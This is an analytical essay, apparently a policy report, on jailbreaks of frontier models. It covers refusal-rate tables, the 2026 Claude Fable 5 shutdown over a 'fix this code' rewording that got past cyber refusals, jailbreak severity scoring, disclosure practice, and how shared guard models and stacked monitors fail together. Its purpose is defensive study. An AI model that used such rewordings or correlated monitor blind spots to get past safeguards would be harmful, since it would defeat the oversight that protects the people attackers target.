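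- **Getting caught.** The figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, without the risk that the company notices the search or the attack that follows.
- **What the model can do.** A jailbroken model gives the attacker only its own abilities. An attacker who needs the best hacking model can't replace it with a cheaper one to break.

The definition also suits requests for information better than long attacks. A jailbreak that works on three quarters of questions is very useful to someone who wants information and can rephrase the questions that fail. But if the failures are random and each one ends the attempt, the same jailbreak completes only about 6% of ten-step attacks (0.75^10). OpenAI's CyberGym test is a better measure for long attacks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

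Still, the difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large to come from details of the method. FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try others, so security depends largely on the least protected capable model they can reach. This argument is convincing for information that all four models have, but less so for the most advanced cyberattacks, where the models' abilities differ more. FAR.AI also says that other companies already use defences that would stop every attack it found.

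### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated its cybersecurity abilities "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later system card also gave results for other subjects, all measured without the filters.

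| Share of jailbreak attempts refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These differences exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to beat its earlier models. Suppose two equally secure models each fail on 5% of all possible attacks, but not the same 5%. In a test of only the attacks that beat the first model, the first would refuse 0% and the second about 95%. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for the older models are to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that program's attacks, but those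 prompts were also designed to beat earlier models.

Other evidence suggests that part of the improvement is real. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers who adapted to its answers over several turns. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the models with their safeguards on and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

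OpenAI's search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. One part of the search used about 200,000 GPU hours. This isn't directly comparable with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI counted only the computing used by the model under attack. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. The card's account of jailbreak testing includes no round by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 every time.

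The next version was worse in some respects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance." SecureBio noticed a related problem before the November launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone get around biological screening. With the biological filters off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request.

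Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout SecureBio's test, so the filters made up for the model's missing refusals. But an attacker who got past the filters would have faced almost no other safeguards, and testing only the finished product would not have revealed this.

The consequences of a successful jailbreak have also grown. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, with its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 test runs. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that these results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

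The setback with GPT-6.2 is also a reason not to use an old result for a new model. FAR.AI's minimum of $14,000 applies to Claude Fable 5, and that model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, could be easier or harder to break.

### Is a patch like a new lock?

When a company patches a jailbreak, the old input stops working for everyone. This is easier in one way than fixing the Saflok hotel locks, because the company's filters run on its own servers and it can update them all without sending a technician to every door.

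But an input similar to a patched jailbreak may still work, whereas an old key doesn't help open a properly made new lock. AISI expected testers to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported, which suggests that similar inputs still worked on GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's tests of Astra, however, suggest that patches and better training may be able to close off a whole family of attacks. OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks and tries them on each new model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls regression testing. According to the system card, the earlier cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on the ExploitBench benchmark, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. The jailbreaks that worked on Astra came from a search for new methods. But a test that counts only working exploits could miss a jailbreak that gives an attacker useful partial help.

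Stricter filters also get in the way of honest users. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, so it lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Patching a universal jailbreak is more like revoking the Xing key in the DVD case than fitting a new lock, because attackers still had other keys that worked just as well. The studios at least knew how many player keys there were, but nobody knows how many universal jailbreaks a model has, and the value of each patch depends on that number.

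A method that biologists use to count fish could give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks exist. Suppose two teams search independently and each finds 20. If 10 jailbreaks appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20/10 = 40, and patching the 30 different ones they found would remove three quarters of that total. If only one appears on both lists, the estimate is 400, and patching all 39 would remove about a tenth.

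The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to find the easiest jailbreaks first. The teams would also have to agree on when two inputs count as the same jailbreak. But OpenAI has received reports on GPT-5.6 from AISI and four private companies, so it may already have the data to attempt an estimate.

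## The worldwide shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

OpenAI dealt with the known jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before releasing it. Anthropic faced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 just after releasing the model, and the US government's response left every user without access to it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to the trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

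That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

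On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so, according to a source familiar with the company. The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

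Talks in Washington stalled the following Tuesday. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

### "Fix this code"

Most of what the public knows about the technique comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". After several manual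 steps, they had scripts for testing its patches.

*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request to fix code could also help an attacker. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, several of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

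This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Two students who both get full marks in an easy exam may still differ greatly on hard problems. To learn whether "fix this code" gave access to Fable 5's special abilities, someone would have to try it on code with flaws that only a model of that class can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post includes no results for harder code.

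The government was worried about the stronger model behind the filters. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an administration official said other models were less of a threat because they did not exceed Mythos's level. The White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong.

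The order probably had reasons beyond the jailbreak, because it also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. A way around Fable 5's safeguards gives nothing new to organisations that already have Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to the Mythos list after the government approved it, including a telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

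Moussouris thought the government was wrong even about what counts as a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the patch. She argued that removing this ability would always make the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls.

How convincing this argument is depends partly on how fast defenders install patches. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, but a defender benefits only once the patch is running, and patching the Saflok hotel locks took years. However, attackers had other capable models in June, so withdrawing Fable 5 probably slowed them very little.

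### A narrow break and a wide remedy

Amazon's technique was a class break because the same wording would probably have worked for any user of Fable 5. It defeated the filter against looking for flaws in a given piece of code, but nothing published about Amazon's paper suggests that it also unlocked help with malware or attacks on live networks.

More serious jailbreaks already existed. According to CNAS, AISI had found one that worked on long agent tasks before the release, although Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

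The shutdown was much broader than the jailbreak that prompted it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak. It warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. This seems right, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But some jailbreaks could be bad enough to justify a recall, so the warning is an argument for agreeing on a threshold for recalls.

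The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic had not separated its users by nationality. Mythos 5 could return earlier because its users were known organisations, which the government could approve by name. If Anthropic had verified its users' identities, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a huge number of people.

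The 90-minute deadline gave Anthropic enough time to withdraw the model but not to fix it. The company announced its repair 18 days after the order.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights, so the essay doubts that this counts as exporting the model. If courts accept the government's reading, officials could restrict any hosted model by letter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the events who already spoke of a "de-facto licensing regime".

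### The new classifier and the safety margin

Like GPT-5.6, Fable 5 has classifiers that check requests and answers. To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts (1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50). Anthropic might notice the attacker first, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the paper, and a differently worded request might succeed more often.

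Anthropic published a list in July of what the classifiers are supposed to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
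| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests is hard to apply. Someone who asks the model to fix a file may not know which flaws the file contains, so the request alone doesn't show whether other models could find them. A classifier that reads the answer would have to judge how hard the flaw was to find. The boundary also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

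Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose users send 100,000 coding requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier might block 90 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 (1%) of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it might block 99 of the harmful requests and about 5,000 (5%) of the harmless ones. The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 440 for each additional harmful request stopped.

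The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which make a request look safer than it is. A slight disguise is enough to get a dangerous request past a classifier that blocks only requests that look clearly dangerous, but with a wide margin, the same disguise may work only for requests that were already nearly harmless. Anthropic classifies Amazon's technique as this kind of jailbreak, which it calls minor. It calls jailbreaks that unlock one dangerous behaviour narrow harmful jailbreaks, and those that unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours universal jailbreaks.

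Fable 5 launched with a much wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic says the June repair flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day. Large organisations may get Mythos 5 instead, but most organisations that need help will never qualify for it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that just asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the classifier. An attacker blocked by the same filter can switch to a less protected model, such as Grok 4.5.

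A developer can narrow the margin again as its classifiers improve. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the next two months, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train its biology classifier, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Anthropic says it still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't give a figure for how many it misses.

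### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. After the June repair this was Opus 4.8, and by August, blocked biology requests went to its successor, Opus 5. This is a form of graceful degradation, which means losing protection in proportion to what was broken instead of all at once. Here the loss of service is also proportionate, since users lose Fable 5 only for requests its filters can't safely handle.

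Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of debugging tasks, the weaker model solves 60%, and the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of requests. If the company refused the blocked requests, users would have 0.95 × 80% = 76% of their tasks solved. If it sent them to the weaker model instead, the figure would be 76% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%. During the June shutdown, when everyone had to use the older models, it would have been 60%.

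A fallback also lets the company send all requests on the affected subject to the weaker model while it repairs a break. Anthropic did this with biology from the first day. In June, it could perhaps have sent every request to find or fix flaws to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have complained, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted this, since they were also worried about Mythos 5.

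The fallback's security advantage is that an attacker whose request the classifier catches gets help only from the weaker model, which has its own safeguards. But an attacker whose jailbreak gets past the classifier can use Fable 5's full abilities. Anthropic also tells users when it switches models, which is fair to honest users but shows attackers which of their attempts the classifier caught.

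### Scoring a jailbreak

This dispute led Anthropic to publish a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. Anthropic wrote it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners so that companies and governments could agree on how serious a jailbreak is. The five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

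The level comes from adding up the scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** beyond existing tools gets the top score of 4 for expert-level help with severe consequences. If the score is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other axes show.
- **Breadth** across targets and tasks is 0 for a technique that works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** is higher the less skill and effort a running attack takes.
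- **Discoverability** gets the full score for a technique that is already public. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

Breadth measures how far a break reaches across requests, and discoverability measures how many attackers can use it. The scale leaves out the share of deployments affected, but for a model that runs on the company's own servers this share is usually close to 100%. It also leaves out whether the jailbreak works on other companies' models, which CNAS wants the government to test. The CNAS scale also has an axis for depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long agent task. OpenAI's CyberGym test suggests that depth matters a great deal.

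Suppose that a jailbreak gets a model to write expert-level exploits for most kinds of web software but needs careful prompting, and that all four axes run from 0 to 4.

| Axis | Only the finder and the developer know it | Someone posts it online | Free models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 |
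| Result | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 | CJS-0 |

The jailbreak and the model are the same in all three columns. Publication raises the score by four points because more attackers can use the technique, and progress elsewhere later reduces it to zero. Anthropic illustrates the second effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but today every scanner detects it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the draft's examples for the two ends of the scale: a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a database attack found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

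Each level stands for several times as much harm as the last, so adding the scores has roughly the effect of multiplying harms. Multiplying makes sense because a jailbreak that twice as many people can use on twice as many targets could do four times the harm.

The CJS scale would not have settled the June dispute. In Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique produced no capability gain, so it would have been rated CJS-0. An official who thought the technique could unlock Mythos-level hacking would have rated its capability gain 3 or 4. But both sides would have known that they disagreed specifically about capability gain, which they could have tested on harder code.

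Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, welcomed the draft but warned that jailbreak scoring could repeat the mistakes of CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. Its writer is cautiously optimistic that the AI industry will learn from them. CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be in theory, regardless of whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected computer does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, since it gives the same score whether the jailbroken model answers customers' questions or controls a company's servers. The newsletter also objects that the companies being graded would own the scale. It would prefer that a body such as OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws, take over.

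In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale makes companies less likely to invent their own, but the companies proposing it are still the ones being graded.

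### Who should hear about a jailbreak first

Warning users about a flaw in ordinary software can help, because they can install a patch or switch off the affected feature, but users of a hosted model can do neither. The people at risk from a cyber jailbreak are the owners of whatever systems an attacker chooses, and most of them may not use the model. An early public warning that includes the technique would therefore help attackers much more than potential victims.

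The developer should usually hear about a jailbreak first, because nobody else can change the filters. Other developers should hear at about the same time if the technique might work on their models. The government can warn likely targets and help them strengthen their defences, which CNAS recommends when a jailbreak enables many more people to attack.

Amazon roughly followed this order, telling Anthropic first and the government soon afterwards, but there was no agreed way to check the finding and decide how urgent it was. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for this. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to have staff watch its main reporting channels around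 the clock.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse that tells all affected companies and the relevant government bodies about a flaw at the same time. Whoever found the flaw would keep it secret for a limited time while the companies worked on a fix, and could then publish it. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated software repairs between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but it works only if the AI companies choose to take part.

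Telling the government about a flaw at the same time as the company could discourage disclosure if the government is likely to respond with a shutdown. Nolan quotes a policy researcher who warned that the June order could make AI companies less open with the government. Outside testers may also hesitate to report flaws if a report about a minor one could take a product away from millions of people. A published threshold for government action would reduce this problem.

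The shutdown seems to have improved one reporting channel. Anthropic now lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, and Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons still requires confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, reasoning that the risks from biology are no smaller.

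The older custom in software security was to wait a few months before publishing a flaw. An AI company may need less time to patch one, because its filters run on its own servers. But if similar inputs still work after the patch, publishing the original input could help attackers find them.

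## Monitor models shared by many deployments

A monitor model is a separate model that reads another model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks harm. OpenAI's safety reasoner and the classifier that Anthropic retrained in June are both monitor models. A good monitor takes a lot of work to train, so companies like to reuse them. A company may run one monitor over several of its own models, or a developer may publish a monitor, usually called a guard model, for other companies to download and run.

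An input that gets past one copy of a guard model will probably get past every copy. Companies can make their copies differ somewhat by setting different thresholds or retraining the model on their own data, but a company that downloads a guard model to save work may not do much of either.

### Published guard models

The best-known guard models are Meta's Llama Guard series. *TRACE* (2026) describes them as versions of Llama that label prompts and answers safe or unsafe by comparing them with a list of risk categories. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, and PolyGuard, from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, covers 17 languages. OpenAI publishes a guard model called gpt-oss-safeguard. *CorrectGuard* (2026) found large differences in accuracy between gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

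A small company that uses a shared monitor gets a much better one than it could build, but it also gets that monitor's weaknesses. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which missed 15% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. The model missed 46% of malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working. Meta built it to recognise harmful content, which is a different task from detecting hidden instructions. Every company that relies on this model alone to protect an agent probably has the same weakness.

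Switching to another guard doesn't always help, because guards from different developers can do poorly on the same kinds of content. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of guards on rules for Instagram, using a score that is 1 for a perfect guard and falls with both misses and false alarms. The guards averaged 0.715 on hate speech but only 0.273 on people misrepresenting their identity.

A published monitor also lets attackers test inputs in private. Suppose 1 in 100 of an attacker's attempts gets past a monitor, and the company that runs it bans an account after five blocked attempts. Each account then has a 4.9% chance of success (1 − 0.99^5), so the attacker needs about 20 accounts, and the company sees nearly 100 failures that it can learn from. An attacker with his own copy of the monitor still needs about 100 attempts, but he can make them on his own computer, so the first input the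 company receives from him is one that works.

Private testing helps defenders too. Researchers could measure how often Llama Guard misses hidden instructions because Meta had published it. For a monitor that runs only on a company's servers, outsiders depend mostly on figures from the company and the testers it chooses.

### The arithmetic of two monitors

One remedy is to run two different monitors and block whatever either flags. If each misses 5% of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, the pair misses only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

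Misses are rarely independent, because some harmful inputs are hard for any monitor to recognise. The correlation ρ measures how far the misses coincide, from 0 for independent monitors to 1 for monitors that always miss the same inputs. If both monitors have the miss rate p, the joint miss rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent monitors. The second is the covariance, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). With p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 2.6%, about ten times the rate for independent monitors.

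| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 1% |

The last column shows that correlation matters more as monitors improve. At ρ = 0.5, two monitors that each miss 5% fail together about 10 times as often as independent ones would, and two that each miss 1% fail together about 50 times as often. A company that multiplies two low miss rates may therefore badly underestimate how often both monitors fail.

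A second monitor is still worth having at ρ = 0.5, since it catches almost half of what the first one misses. But it also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair can block up to 2%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for monitors with different miss rates:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They point out that security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards, but that nobody had measured ρ for any pair of them. When they measured it on small, older models, the safeguards' failures overlapped, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Estimates based on separate measurements of each safeguard overstated how safe the stack was.

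The formula also doesn't account for who chooses the inputs. A ρ measured on a fixed test set describes only that test set, and an attacker will look for inputs that both monitors miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat an attack on the complete stack as a separate measurement that the other figures can't replace.

### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

Most monitors are language models, so it matters how similar language models' errors are in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and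 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but on the first leaderboard accuracy mattered more. Two models from one company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5 points. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate ones again made more similar errors.

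Monitors bought from two suppliers may not be different. On the first leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

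They also found that models are lenient when grading similar models. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions, and gave higher marks to models that made the same mistakes as they did, even after a correction for accuracy. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A monitor built from the model it watches may be lenient in the same way.

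Neither of these studies gives a ρ for the formula. Agreement on a wrong answer is measured only among cases where both models failed, whereas ρ also depends on how often they fail together. Two later papers measured ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 examples had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote got 72.0% right,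 and the best single model got 71.8%.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. The table gives their results for 400 pairs. The newest models had the highest correlation. The six frontier models are the three in the second row and three versions of Google's Gemini.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
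|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies, made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their correlation was 0.60 on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Frontier models from different companies were about as similar as the Gemini models were to each other.

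The errors of a frontier model and a small open model were much less correlated, at 0.07 on average. This can make a weak partner useful. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on 4.8% of pairs. If one of them is replaced by an open model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, both are wrong on only 3.6%. Weak judges can outvote good ones in a majority vote, but not when two monitors block whatever either one flags. The weaker monitor would probably block many more harmless requests, though.

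More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes, but there are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.12 between the errors of the two best models in its test, Claude and Gemini, although it used only 62 questions. Nobody has established what causes the trend. Progress may remove the errors peculiar to one model faster than the errors all models share. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert advice, assumes this in its model. Hossain and colleagues tested another explanation, that training on people's preferences makes models more alike, but in their small experiment such training slightly lowered the correlation.

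All of these experiments used quiz questions or comparisons of answers. A monitor has to recognise harmful requests, even disguised ones, and the correlation could be higher or lower on that task.

Programmers met the same problem long before language models. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 people independently wrote the same program, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

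Combining the programs still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A monitor's list of what to block is something like a specification, and two monitors that work from the same list may share its gaps even if their developers train them very differently.

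### How OpenAI separates its safeguards

All three GPT-5.6 models share OpenAI's safety reasoner, but Sol and Terra each have their own activation classifiers. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for technical reasons, but the separation may also limit how far a break spreads, since Terra's classifiers might catch an input that Sol's miss.

For biology, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests separately from training its classifiers, to "decorrelate our safeguards". If the model and the classifier learned from the same examples, both would probably fail on the kinds of request those examples left out. Separate training makes the classifier more likely to recognise a request that the model wrongly answers. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this for cybersecurity.

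Separate training can't remove every shared cause of failure. OpenAI's threat scenarios guide the refusal training, and the safety reasoner works from a list of threats. If OpenAI's experts overlooked a route to a biological weapon, both safeguards might miss it.

OpenAI's test of the two-stage filter gives some idea of how much the checks overlap. The first three columns of figures show recall, the share of dangerous examples caught.

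| | Check on prompts | Check on answers | Whole filter | Missed by whole filter | Expected if the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

If the filter catches an example whenever either check flags it, and all three figures come from the same examples, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure is close to 0.87, the highest possible value for two checks with these miss rates. For cybersecurity, adding the check on prompts to the check on answers therefore raises the share of examples caught by less than one percentage point. This isn't too surprising, because both checks belong to the same monitoring system.

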